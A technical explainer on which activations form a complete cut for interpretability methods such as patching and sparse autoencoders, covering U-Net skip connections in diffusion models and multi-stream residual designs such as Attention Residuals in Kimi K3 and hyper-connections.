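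The first half of a U-Net, the encoder, repeatedly shrinks the feature map and adds channels until it reaches the smallest grid, the bottleneck. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the map again. At each resolution, a skip connection copies the encoder's map directly to the decoder. These connections all carry information around the bottleneck, so it is only a partial cut, even though it seems a natural place to summarise the network because it is the deepest layer and has the coarsest grid.

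### Counting the activations in the original U-Net

Each encoder level of the original network has two 3×3 convolutions with ReLUs, followed by max pooling, which keeps the largest value in every 2×2 square. After four poolings and two more convolutions, the network reaches the bottleneck's output, d(5). If e(k) is the encoder's map at level k just before pooling, each decoder level computes

d(k) = C([U(d(k+1)), crop(e(k))])

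U doubles the height and width and halves the number of channels, the square brackets denote concatenation, and C is two more convolutions with ReLUs. The network crops e(k) because its convolutions remove the border of every map, which leaves the decoder's maps smaller than the encoder's. Information in the cropped border can reach the output only through the deeper levels.

The bottleneck supplies only one of the two inputs to d(4), and the levels above it each read another encoder map. A complete cut at the bottleneck therefore has to hold d(5) and all four cropped maps, which is the rule that Yeganegi and colleagues give for U-Nets. In the paper's diagram, the input is a tile of 572 × 572 pixels and the sizes are:

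- bottleneck: 28 × 28 × 1,024 = 802,816
- skip at level 4: 56 × 56 × 512 = 1,605,632
- skip at level 3: 104 × 104 × 256 = 2,768,896
- skip at level 2: 200 × 200 × 128 = 5,120,000
- skip at level 1: 392 × 392 × 64 = 9,834,496

The four skip tensors have 19,329,024 numbers in total, so the bottleneck makes up only about 4% of the complete cut. Each skip tensor leaves the cut once the decoder has read it (sizes in millions):

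| Position in the decoder | Current map | Skips still to be read | Complete cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| bottleneck, d(5) | 0.80 | 19.33 | 20.13 |
| after level 4 | 1.38 | 17.72 | 19.11 |
| after level 3 | 2.56 | 14.95 | 17.51 |
| after level 2 | 4.92 | 9.83 | 14.75 |
| after level 1 | 9.63 | 0 | 9.63 |

Only after level 1 is the decoder's map a complete cut by itself.

These counts don't measure information. The input tile is also a complete cut, with only 327,184 grey values, so the skip tensors must be highly redundant. Even the bottleneck has more than twice as many numbers as the tile, and is narrow only in height and width. Pooling can still discard positions. If a 2×2 square contains one 9 and three 1s, pooling returns 9 wherever the 9 was. Unless another channel records the position, the decoder can get it only from the skip connection. Ronneberger and colleagues included these connections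 so that the network could locate things precisely.

The graph doesn't determine how much a trained decoder relies on the bottleneck and how much on the skip connections. A decoder could learn to ignore either one. If it ignored the skips, the bottleneck would be a complete cut in practice. Most of the evidence on how trained decoders use the two comes from diffusion models.

### Complete cuts in a diffusion model

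A diffusion model starts from random noise. At each step, the U-Net receives the noisy image x(t), the timestep t and usually a text prompt, and predicts the noise ε in the image. A formula called the sampler then computes a slightly cleaner image. In a common version,

P = (x(t) − √(1 − α(t)) · ε) / √α(t)

x(t−1) = √α(t−1) · P + √(1 − α(t−1) − σ(t)²) · ε + σ(t) · z(t)

P is the current estimate of the finished image. The schedule α rises towards 1 as the noise disappears, z(t) is fresh random noise, and σ(t) sets its size.

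The U-Net's computation at step t can affect later steps only through the noisy image x(t−1). A complete cut between steps therefore consists of x(t−1), the prompt, the remaining timesteps and any noise the sampler will add later (none if σ is zero throughout). The cut includes no bottleneck or skip tensors, because the U-Net computes new ones from x(t−1).

This cut can be small. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, works on a compressed image with an eighth of the height and width. For a 512 × 512 picture, that is 64 × 64 positions with 4 channels, or 16,384 numbers. *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections* (Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) describes a skip tensor in the same model with 1,280 × 16 × 16 = 327,680 numbers. Some samplers need a larger cut. UniPC, the sampler used in that paper, reuses predictions from earlier steps, so the cut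 must include those too.

Within a step, the prompt also bypasses the bottleneck. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) describes how the prompt enters SDXL Turbo, an image generator that needs only one to four steps. Eleven transformer blocks in the encoder, bottleneck and decoder receive the prompt through cross-attention, in which positions in the image attend to the words of the text, so the decoder's blocks get the prompt directly. Diffusion U-Nets usually also feed the timestep into blocks throughout the network.

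If two runs have different prompts, copying the bottleneck and every skip tensor from the first run into the second doesn't reproduce the first run's prediction, because the decoder still receives the second prompt. Even the U-Net's final prediction ε is not a complete cut of the whole step, because the sampler's formula also uses x(t) directly.

### Editing the bottleneck

In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) edited images by adding a shift to the bottleneck map. They used models already trained on faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits, and left the weights unchanged. For each edit, they trained a small network on 1,000 images to produce the shift. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well images match text, to reward changes such as "face" to "smiling face". They applied the shift in the early steps, which determine the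 overall content.

The same shift had the same effect on different images, and scaling it up or down changed the strength of the edit. Editing the bottleneck also worked better than editing the U-Net's output, ε, where a shift optimised for one image distorted others. In a study with 80 participants and 40 sets of images, Kwon and colleagues compared their edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each edit. Participants preferred the bottleneck edits overall in 94.92% of judgements for ordinary changes to faces, 63.13% for changes to kinds of face outside the training data, and 76.81% for churches.

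This is good evidence that the bottleneck can control such attributes, but weaker evidence that the model normally represents them only there, because the shifts were trained to produce the desired effect. The skip connections probably help these edits look natural, since they still supply the details of the original face.

Kwon and colleagues used the edited prediction only to compute P, and the unedited one for the second term of the sampler, because they argue that shifts in both terms would cancel out. For example, if α(t) = 0.5, α(t−1) = 0.51 and σ = 0, raising ε by 1 lowers the first term by 0.714 and raises the second by 0.700, so x(t−1) changes by only −0.014. But small changes can add up over many steps. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) found that edits also work when both terms use the edited prediction, and that the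 asymmetric method only amplifies them. The symmetric method also runs the U-Net once per step instead of twice.

An edit to the bottleneck leaves the skip tensors unchanged for only one step. The edit changes x(t−1), and the encoder computes the next skip tensors from x(t−1), so the skips carry the change from then on. The final image therefore doesn't isolate the bottleneck's contribution. An experimenter could isolate it by resetting the skip tensors at every step to their values from the unedited run.

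In *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024) replaced one image's entire bottleneck map at each step with the map from a second image's run. The resulting pictures showed the person from the second image with the colours and background of the first, but were severely distorted.

Jeong and colleagues suspect that a mismatch between the bottleneck and the skips causes the distortion. In normal runs, the size of the bottleneck map correlates with the size of the skip tensor that joins it, at roughly 0.3 or more, and strongly in the early steps. When the two come from different images, the correlation is around zero. Blending the two images' bottleneck maps while keeping the original map's size gave fewer artifacts. Patching a complete cut within one step would avoid the mismatch, since the bottleneck and all the skips would come from the same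 run.

### Reweighting the backbone and the skips

*FreeU* (Si, Huang and colleagues, 2023) changes the balance between a decoder level's two inputs, the "backbone" map from the level below and the skip tensor. The paper analyzes both by frequency, where low frequencies are smooth, large-scale variation and high frequencies are edges, texture and noise.

The skip tensors contained a lot of high-frequency information. Multiplying the backbone map by a larger factor improved the images and reduced their high frequencies, while rescaling the skips made almost no difference. Si and colleagues concluded that the backbone does most of the denoising and that the skips mainly add high-frequency features, which can make the decoder rely less on the backbone.

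The FreeU method needs no training. It multiplies half of the backbone's channels by a factor that depends on the average activation at each position, and weakens the low frequencies of the skip tensor to keep textures from becoming too smooth. In a 35-participant comparison with unmodified Stable Diffusion, FreeU's images got 85.88% of the votes for matching the prompt and 85.34% for image quality. The results for video were similar.

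People clearly preferred the images, but that preference is weaker evidence of what each path carries. The backbone map at a decoder level includes everything the decoder has read from deeper skips, so it can't be treated as the bottleneck's output alone. A small effect from rescaling a skip tensor doesn't show that the decoder could work without that tensor. If weakening the skips' low frequencies changes the textures, the skips must carry more than fine detail.

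*Dynamic Importance in Diffusion U-Net for Enhanced Image Synthesis* (2025) weights the U-Net's components by their estimated importance at each timestep, and criticises FreeU's fixed weights because they may change a subject's identity. When the researchers inverted their importance scores, the results usually got worse, but stayed better than those of the unmodified model. Even weights chosen against the theory can therefore improve images, so an improvement is weak evidence for the theory.

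*F-scheduler* (2025) points out that FreeU also changes how far the image moves at each denoising step, with larger moves at the beginning. This matters most when there are few steps. Some of FreeU's benefit may therefore come from a different path through the denoising process rather than from a better balance between the two inputs.

### Where Stable Diffusion keeps the layout

Schaerf and colleagues tested the skip connections more directly by swapping them. Stable Diffusion has twelve, in four groups of three. They generated an image A, stored its skip tensors at every timestep, and then generated an image B from the same initial noise with a different prompt, inserting one group of A's tensors at a time. They also tried this with the bottleneck:

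| Copied from A into B | Effect on B |
|---|---|
| bottleneck | almost imperceptible |
| the three skips closest to the bottleneck | limited |
| the next three | A's layout with B's colours and patterns |
| the next three | random distortions |
| the three furthest from the bottleneck | similar to blending the pixels of A and B |

In one example, the second group of skips carried over the outline of an elephant and its savannah, while the zebra's stripes and the colours of B remained. Two skips in this group mattered most. One had little effect alone and the other transferred only the foreground, but together they determined the whole layout. As with attention heads, patching each one separately at a partial cut missed an effect that appeared only when they were patched together.

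Inserting A's skips in the first half of the denoising steps determined the foreground's content, and inserting them in the second half determined the background. The first and last 150 of the 1,000 timesteps had little effect on either.

These results conflict with the simple view that the bottleneck carries content and the skips carry details. Layout is a large-scale property, yet in Stable Diffusion it passes through the middle skips. Schaerf and colleagues note that their bottleneck result contradicts earlier work on diffusion models.

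The text prompt may explain much of the difference. The models in the earlier swapping experiments had no prompt, so their decoders could get the image's content only from the bottleneck and the skips. Stable Diffusion's decoder can also get it directly from B's prompt, even when the bottleneck comes from A. However, the models also differ in their training data and in whether they work on compressed images, and neither experiment separates these causes. Schaerf and colleagues judged the swaps by looking at the resulting pictures, so they didn't measure how much each path contributes.

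Researchers still choose the bottleneck for summaries. *CASL* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on the bottleneck, an 8 × 8 grid with 512 channels, in models of faces, churches and dogs. It cites earlier editing results as a reason for choosing this layer, and adds that the layer "is not directly influenced by skip connections". No long skip connection feeds into the bottleneck, so this is true of its input. But the skips carry information from earlier layers around the bottleneck to the decoder, and even a perfect autoencoder on the bottleneck would miss that information.

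### Sparse autoencoders in SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the four of SDXL Turbo's eleven transformer blocks that they had found to affect the image most. One is in the encoder, one in the bottleneck and two in the decoder. They recorded each block's update, which is what the block adds to its input, at all 256 positions for 1.5 million prompts. Like an attention head's output, an update is only a partial cut, and here the long skips and the prompt also bypass it.

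To test the features, they generated 296 pairs of images, covering nine categories of edit. Each pair used the same noise and nearly identical prompts, such as one for a pig and one for a bunny. They moved features from the pig's run into the bunny's, only where the animal appeared in the picture. For the same amount of change to the image, moving features made it match the new prompt better than moving single neurons or whole activations did, except when the task was to delete an object. Moving whole activations was also very effective, and moving more features gave similar results.

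A deleted object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture, probably because the prompt still named it and the other seven transformer blocks could read the prompt unedited.

Surkov and colleagues also counted how often each block supplied the features chosen for an edit. One decoder block supplied most of the features for edits to colour, material, background and style, and the other decoder block supplied most of them for the remaining edits, such as changing an object. The bottleneck block had little influence, which fits the result in Stable Diffusion. But this is weaker evidence than a swap of the whole bottleneck, because changing one block's update leaves most of the bottleneck map in place.

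The counts can also understate a block's role. The encoder block rarely supplied the chosen features, although it had strong effects when the researchers edited images by hand. They suspect it determines the overall composition. If so, it had little to change in this test, because both images in a pair start from the same noise and have similar prompts.

The features, trained on one-step generation, also worked in the standard SDXL model, which takes many steps. That model runs its U-Net twice per step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

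ε = ε_without + g · (ε_with − ε_without)

A complete cut inside the U-Net must therefore include both runs. Surkov and colleagues found that when they added a feature to both runs, its effects inhibited each other. If the feature raises both predictions by δ, ε also rises by δ. If it raises only the prediction with the prompt, ε rises by gδ, which is 7.5δ for the value of g that Schaerf and colleagues use. Surkov and colleagues instead add the feature to one run and subtract it from the other, which gives (2g − 1)δ, or 14δ, by the same calculation.

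### Diffusion transformers

Many newer image generators use a transformer instead of a U-Net. A diffusion transformer splits the noisy image into patches, treats each as a token, and usually keeps the number of tokens constant. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Skip-Tuning in Diffusion Sampling* (2024), a paper on shrinking the skip tensors of U-Nets, notes that these transformers are not designed with long-range skip connections. A complete cut after a block therefore consists of the residual vectors at all positions, as in a language model, with the timestep and any other conditioning as side inputs.

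Unlike in a language model, no single position becomes sufficient near the end, because the output covers every patch. The prompt can also have its own positions. In FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, text tokens and image tokens exchange information through attention, so the image tokens alone are a partial cut until the last attention layer.

Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to diffusion models that use transformers instead of U-Nets. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) applied them to FLUX.1, and *D-Scope* (2026) uses them to decompose and steer diffusion transformers. Surkov and colleagues also edited FLUX.1's images with an autoencoder trained on one of its layers. *DifFRACT* used its transcoders to trace connections between features in FLUX.1[schnell]. Two of its findings held in a second version of FLUX.1, but only their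 direction held in Stable Diffusion 3.5, so it is unclear how much of this carries over between models.

Some diffusion transformers, such as U-ViT, have long skip connections from early blocks to late ones, so even the full set of residual vectors after a middle block is only a partial cut. *Latent Space Editing in Transformer-Based Flow Matching* (2023) warns that editing methods developed for the U-Net's bottleneck may not transfer to U-ViT, because they rely on a reduced grid that U-ViT lacks.

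Diffusion models can also generate text, by starting from masked tokens and filling them in over several steps. Between steps, the complete cut contains the partly completed text instead of a noisy image. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trains two autoencoders on the residual vectors of such models, one for masked positions and one for positions that already have a token. Each autoencoder covers only a partial cut, because attention lets the two groups of positions exchange information in later blocks. Covering the complete cut after a block requires both autoencoders and their reconstruction errors.

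## Transformers without a single residual vector

In an ordinary transformer, one vector per position carries everything that later blocks use. Some recent language models have no such vector. Their layers either read many earlier outputs separately or share several parallel streams, so a complete cut in the middle of the network must include several vectors per position.

### Attention Residuals

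An ordinary transformer adds up the outputs of its layers with equal weight. In *Attention Residuals*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues at Moonshot AI (2026) argue that this makes the sum grow uncontrollably with depth, and that each layer's contribution becomes a shrinking part of it. Their method, Attention Residuals (AttnRes), instead lets each layer read its own weighted average of the earlier outputs.

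Count each attention layer and each MLP layer as one sublayer. Let o(0) be the embedding at some position and o(i) the output of sublayer i there. In Su's *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), the input to sublayer t is

h(t) = Σᵢ α(t, i) · o(i)

α(t, i) = exp(q(t) · N(o(i))) / Σⱼ exp(q(t) · N(o(j)))

where both sums run from 0 to t−1 and N is RMSNorm. The vector q(t) belongs to sublayer t and stays the same for every text, but the weights α still vary from token to token because the outputs do. The weights add up to one. After the last sublayer, one more read of this kind produces the vector from which the model computes the logits.

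*Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) states explicitly that each position mixes only its own earlier outputs. Information still moves between positions only in the attention sublayers, so a complete cut has to cover all positions until the last attention sublayer.

In the computation graph, every output has an arrow to every later read, while the mixture h(t) has an arrow only to sublayer t. The sublayers after t receive the earlier outputs along paths that bypass h(t), so h(t) is a partial cut, even when taken at all positions together.

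As a small example, suppose each vector is a single number and the weights are fixed. The first sublayer receives the embedding e and writes o(1) = 6 − e. The second receives h(2), the average of e and o(1), and writes o(2) = h(2) − 2. The last read gives the output y = 0.6 · e + 0.2 · o(1) + 0.2 · o(2).

| Run | e | o(1) | h(2) | o(2) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.2 |

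The second sublayer receives 3 in both runs, so patching its input from run B into run A changes nothing, and the whole difference in y travels through paths that bypass it. An ordinary residual stream would hold e + o(1) = 6 in both runs, so no later layer's output could differ between them. Here y differs because the last read gives e more weight than o(1).

Continuing the computation from just before the last read requires e, o(1) and o(2) separately. Replacing only e at that point gives an output of 1.8, which is further from run A's output than run B's output is.

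After sublayer t, the complete cut is the whole list o(0), o(1), …, o(t), much as in a DenseNet block. An ordinary transformer also has such a list, but the sum of its entries is a smaller complete cut. With AttnRes, no single sum is enough for all later layers, because each layer weights the list differently. One vector is enough only after the last read has produced its mixture at the last position.

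With AttnRes, the list always includes the embedding, so the complete cut contains the embeddings of all tokens, and therefore the whole text, at every depth before the last read. A probe on the complete cut can always recover the words, whether or not later layers use them. In an ordinary transformer, by contrast, layers can overwrite the embedding, so finding a particular word with a probe on a late block's residual vectors is informative.

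### How many vectors the cut needs

The full version of AttnRes has to keep every output until the end. For large models, Chen and colleagues designed Block AttnRes, which divides the layers into groups and adds up the outputs within each group. (They call the groups "blocks", but each can contain many of the attention-and-MLP blocks described earlier.) Each sublayer reads the embedding, the sums of the finished groups and, once the current group has produced an output, that group's running sum.

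Within a group, the model therefore still has an ordinary running sum, which starts again from nothing at each boundary. Later layers can't separate the outputs inside a finished group, so the complete cut needs only the group's sum. For a model with 48 sublayers and eight sublayers to a group, the number of vectors per position is:

| Place of the cut | Ordinary stream | Full AttnRes | Block AttnRes |
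|---|---|---|---|
| after sublayer 8 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| after sublayer 20 | 1 | 21 | 4 |
| after sublayer 24 | 1 | 25 | 4 |
| after sublayer 48 | 1 | 49 | 7 |
| after the last read | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After sublayer 20, the four vectors are the embedding, two finished sums and one unfinished sum. After sublayer 48, the seven vectors are the embedding and six finished sums.

Su trained models of this depth, with 0.5 billion parameters, and varied the number of groups. With 4, 8 and 16 groups, the last read has 5, 9 and 17 sources. The lowest losses were 2.948, 2.944 and 2.946, compared with 2.997 for an ordinary residual stream. Each figure is the best of eight settings, mostly with one training run per setting, so these results don't reliably rank the three group sizes. But if the result holds for larger models, a developer could choose five vectors instead of 17 and get almost the same performance.

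Several variants change how a layer calculates its weights but leave the cut unchanged. Su's own method computes the scores from only some coordinates of each output, although later layers still receive the whole output. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) applies several independent sets of weights to the same list. DenseFormer, an earlier design, uses weights that are fixed after training.

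*Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) also raises the question of what the list should contain. Suppose it held the running totals 4, 6 and 7 instead of the outputs 4, 2 and 1. Subtracting each total from the next recovers the outputs, so both lists are equally complete. But a high weight on the 7 would not show which sublayer the reader depends on, because all of them contributed to that total.

### Kimi K3 and other models with Attention Residuals

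Kimi confirmed that K3, its language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses Attention Residuals. The diagram in the announcement labels the sources as the embedding and earlier blocks, which suggests that K3 uses the grouped version. According to the model card, K3 has 93 layers and a width of 7,168.

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) is more specific. The vLLM team, which makes software for running language models, worked with Moonshot on support for K3, and describes the method there as Block AttnRes with up to eight stored vectors plus the current running sum. Su likewise counts eight groups and at most nine sources, including the embedding. The two descriptions agree. In the last group, the eight stored vectors are the embedding and seven finished sums, and the unfinished sum is the ninth.

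A complete cut late in K3 has up to 9 × 7,168 = 64,512 numbers per token, compared with 7,168 for a single residual vector. With 93 attention and 93 MLP sublayers, the full version of AttnRes would end with 187 vectors, or about 1.34 million numbers per token.

K3 also needs a different cut between tokens when it generates text. In 69 of its 93 layers, attention keeps a fixed-size recurrent state and a short convolution state. The other 24 keep a cache that grows with the text. A cut between one token and the next includes the states and caches of all 93 layers, but none of the nine vectors, because no later token mixes them into its own average.

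Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3 uses no positional embeddings in any layer, so a researcher continuing from a cut doesn't need to match position numbers as a side input. Token order still matters through the recurrent layers and the causal mask.

Yandex's open-weight model, described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), also uses Block AttnRes, with eight sublayers per group. The model has 80 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token.

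The released version of Kimi Linear, a smaller model from Moonshot, can only serve as an example of an ordinary stream. Raschka's notes on K3 list Attention Residuals as already part of the model, but according to Raschka's *attention residuals*, the released model uses ordinary addition, and Moonshot tested the new method in a separate experiment. Moonshot trained two models with the Kimi Linear architecture from scratch on the same amount of text, one with each kind of residual path. Such a pair would be ideal for comparing interpretability methods, because the residual path is the main difference between the two models.

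Others may adopt the method because it adds little overhead. Raschka reports from K3's technical documentation that the method improves performance slightly but consistently, with an overhead of about 4% in training and 2% in running the model.

### Hyper-connections

Hyper-connections keep several residual streams at once. González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, describe them in the same notation as AttnRes. For one token, let X(ℓ) be a matrix whose columns are the streams after sublayer ℓ. The sublayer receives a weighted combination of the streams and writes its output δ back to all of them:

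δ = F(N(X(ℓ−1) · p))

X(ℓ) = X(ℓ−1) · R + δ · wᵀ

F is the attention or MLP sublayer. The vector p sets how much of each stream F receives, the matrix R mixes the streams, and w sets how much of F's output goes to each stream. The model computes p, R and w from X(ℓ−1), so the cut doesn't need to include them. The complete cut after sublayer ℓ is all columns of X(ℓ) at all positions, and any single stream is a partial cut.

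DeepSeek's version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), keeps signals stable over many layers by restricting R. Its rows and columns each add up to approximately one. If they add up to exactly one, mixing leaves the total of the streams unchanged, and the total s follows an update that looks very familiar:

s(ℓ) = s(ℓ−1) + c · δ

where c is the sum of the entries of w. A researcher with tools for ordinary transformers might be tempted to add up the streams and treat the total as the residual vector. That would be a mistake, because later layers don't weight the streams equally. Suppose there are two streams and the next layer takes 0.75 of the first and 0.25 of the second. If they hold 3 and 1, the layer receives 2.5. If they hold 1 and 3, it receives 1.5, although the total is 4 both times.

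DeepSeek V4 uses mHC, according to Raschka. GLM-5.3-Flash also uses it, with four streams, so a complete cut between its sublayers has four vectors per position at any depth. An AttnRes cut grows with depth because AttnRes keeps earlier outputs separate instead of writing them into a fixed number of streams.

### A residual stream with something beside it

Some designs keep the ordinary running sum and add another route alongside it. These are the easiest to misread because the residual vector is still there.

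González-Martínez and colleagues propose a design of this kind, Linear Depth Memory. In its simplest form, each token has a residual vector x and a matrix M that stores earlier outputs. A sublayer receives x + M · q, where q is a query, and writes its output v to both:

x ← x + v

M ← M + v · kᵀ

The key k determines where in the matrix the output goes. If x is 6, M is the row (4, 2) and q is (1, 0), the sublayer receives 10. If M is instead (2, 4), it receives 8. The vector x is therefore only a partial cut, even though it follows the same update rule as an ordinary residual stream.

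The main version updates M with recursive least squares, a method that revises a best fit as each data point arrives. This requires a second matrix, P. No sublayer receives P as input, but P belongs in the complete cut because the model uses it to calculate every later change to M. The fast implementation also postpones parts of some updates to M to reduce memory traffic, so a program that stops between two updates must store the postponed parts too.

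In tests on models with 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters, this design predicted text better than an ordinary transformer, mHC and AttnRes. These models are small, and the gain may not hold at the scale of K3.

The same reasoning applies when a network sends values, keys or embeddings from an early layer straight to later ones. To complete the cut, one adds whatever the later layers still use:

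| Direct path past block ℓ | What to add to the residual vectors |
|---|---|
| values from block 1, mixed into the values of later blocks | those values, at every position |
| keys and values of one layer, reused by later layers | those keys and values, at every position |
| embeddings, added to the input of later blocks | the embeddings, at every position |
| a separate embedding table for each layer | the tokens themselves |

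Suppose a later head uses the average of a value from the residual stream and the corresponding value from block 1. In run A both are 2, so the average is 2. In run B they are 4 and 6, so the average is 5. Patching every residual vector from run B into run A gives the head (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 instead of 5, because the value from block 1 still comes from run A. In an ordinary transformer, the same patch would reproduce run B.

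Adding embeddings or tokens to the cut completes it only trivially, as adding the MLP outputs did. But their direct paths interfere less with experiments that patch one position. If both prompts end in the same token, the embedding at that position is the same in both runs and can't carry a difference around the patch. Except in the first block, values from an early layer usually can, because attention may already have mixed in information from other words.

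### Does losing the single vector make models harder to interpret?

Interpretability researchers were divided on this question after Kimi K3's release in July 2026. Some regarded the change as a serious loss. With an ordinary residual stream, they can search one vector, since anything that matters to the later layers must be in it. In an AttnRes model, they have to search the outputs of many layers, or at least of many groups of layers.

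Others expected the change to help. Attention weights between words are among the few numbers inside a transformer that a person can interpret without much further analysis, because they show where a head takes its information from. AttnRes provides similar weights over depth, whereas in an ordinary transformer it takes a separate experiment to find out which earlier layers a given layer depends on.

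The reply was that weights between layers are harder to interpret than weights between words. If a head attends from "it" to "the dog", a reader can reasonably guess the head's purpose from the words, but if layer 60 gives most of its weight to layer 12, a reader learns little without already knowing what layer 12 computes.

This objection is stronger for K3 than for full AttnRes. K3's eight groups average about 23 sublayers each, so a high weight on one group does not show which sublayer wrote the important part.

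Softmax attention keeps a separate key and value for each word, whereas a recurrent network compresses the whole text into a state of fixed size. AttnRes similarly keeps each layer's output separate, so it may be easier to decompose than a sum. But like a single layer's output, a single word's key and value are not a complete cut. Only the whole cache is, which makes the comparison a weaker answer to people who regret losing the single-vector bottleneck.

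Losing the single residual vector seems to matter, but less than it first appears. Even in an ordinary transformer, a complete cut usually requires one vector per position, and in K3 it requires up to nine per position. Autoencoders and patching therefore take more compute in K3 but are still possible.

There is also a gain in return. A feature in an ordinary residual vector could come from any earlier layer, while a feature in the sum of K3's third group must come from a layer in that group. (The layer may have copied it from an earlier group, so this identifies the writer but not necessarily the origin.)

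Some people who disliked the change also thought that research plans shouldn't depend on architectures staying the same. AttnRes models give researchers a reason to develop methods that work on both kinds of model, which would be more useful than methods tied to a single residual vector.

### What the weights over depth show

How informative the weights are depends partly on how concentrated they are. Su measured this with an "effective number of sources", which is 1 if a read puts all its weight on one source and k if it spreads its weight evenly over k sources. Averaged over a million tokens, the last read of the 48-sublayer model had these values:

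| | Standard keys | Keys with 64 of 1,024 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Full AttnRes, 49 sources | 19.02 | 36.90 |
| Eight groups, 9 sources | 3.62 | 5.47 |

The last read draws on the outputs of more than one or two layers. With full AttnRes, its weights are as spread out as an even average of 19 outputs, so a diagram of them would have many arrows.

The spread also depends heavily on the number of key coordinates. When Su increased it from 16 to 512 in the full version, the effective number of sources fell from 44.57 to 29.85 and the loss improved slightly, from 2.973 to 2.958. At 768 coordinates, the effective number of sources fell further, to 27.42, but the loss rose to 2.962. The weights describe what a particular model does, but models that perform about equally well can distribute them very differently.

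Averaging over tokens can also hide how a layer's weights vary from token to token. Kimi's interactive explainer describes heat maps of the weights in a model with 16 attention and 16 MLP layers, in which the two kinds of layer had different patterns. (The numbers displayed in the explainer are illustrative, not measured.) In such a heat map, a layer that reads the embedding for half of all tokens and a late output for the other half would look as if it read both for every token.

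A layer output's contribution depends on its size as well as its weight. The model uses normalised outputs to compute the weights but applies those weights to the original outputs, so a large output can dominate even with a low weight. For example, an output of size 50 with weight 0.2 contributes 10, while an output of size 1 with weight 0.8 contributes 0.8. Chen and colleagues report that AttnRes makes the sizes of layer outputs more uniform, which should reduce this problem but need not remove it.

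The scores behind these weights should be easier to explain than those between words. A head's score for a pair of words depends on two vectors that both change with the text, but in AttnRes one of the two vectors, q(t), is constant. If an autoencoder decomposes an output into a sum of features and an error, then, ignoring normalisation, each feature with direction d and activation z adds z · (q(t) · d) to the score. One could therefore list the features that make layer t read a given source without considering pairs of features.

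K3's queries may be simple enough to help with this. Su examined 186 of them and found that, by an entropy-based measure, they used the equivalent of about 603 of their 7,168 coordinates on average.

### Patching and editing separate sources

None of these measurements uses probes, autoencoders or patching. Those methods must be adapted to test a complete cut in an AttnRes model. To patch one position after a given layer, an experimenter must replace every source at that position. Replacing only the current group's running sum would leave old values in the earlier groups, which later layers can still read.

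Splicing has the same problem, so testing the complete cut means replacing all the sources at once, at all positions.

An edit to one source also changes what each later read receives from that source, and it can change how much weight the source gets. Suppose two sources hold 4 and 2 and each has a weight of 0.5, so the mixture is 3. Raising the 4 to 5 gives 3.5 if the weights stay the same. If the first source's weight also rises to 0.6, the mixture becomes 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8.

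Su separates these two effects mathematically and shows that an edit can avoid the second one in the low-rank version, where the scores depend only on the last r coordinates of each source. If an edit u doesn't change those coordinates, the weights in that read stay the same and the mixture changes by α · u. With 128 key coordinates out of 1,024, an experimenter can edit the other 896 and predict the change to a read exactly, although the sublayer that receives the mixture still responds nonlinearly.
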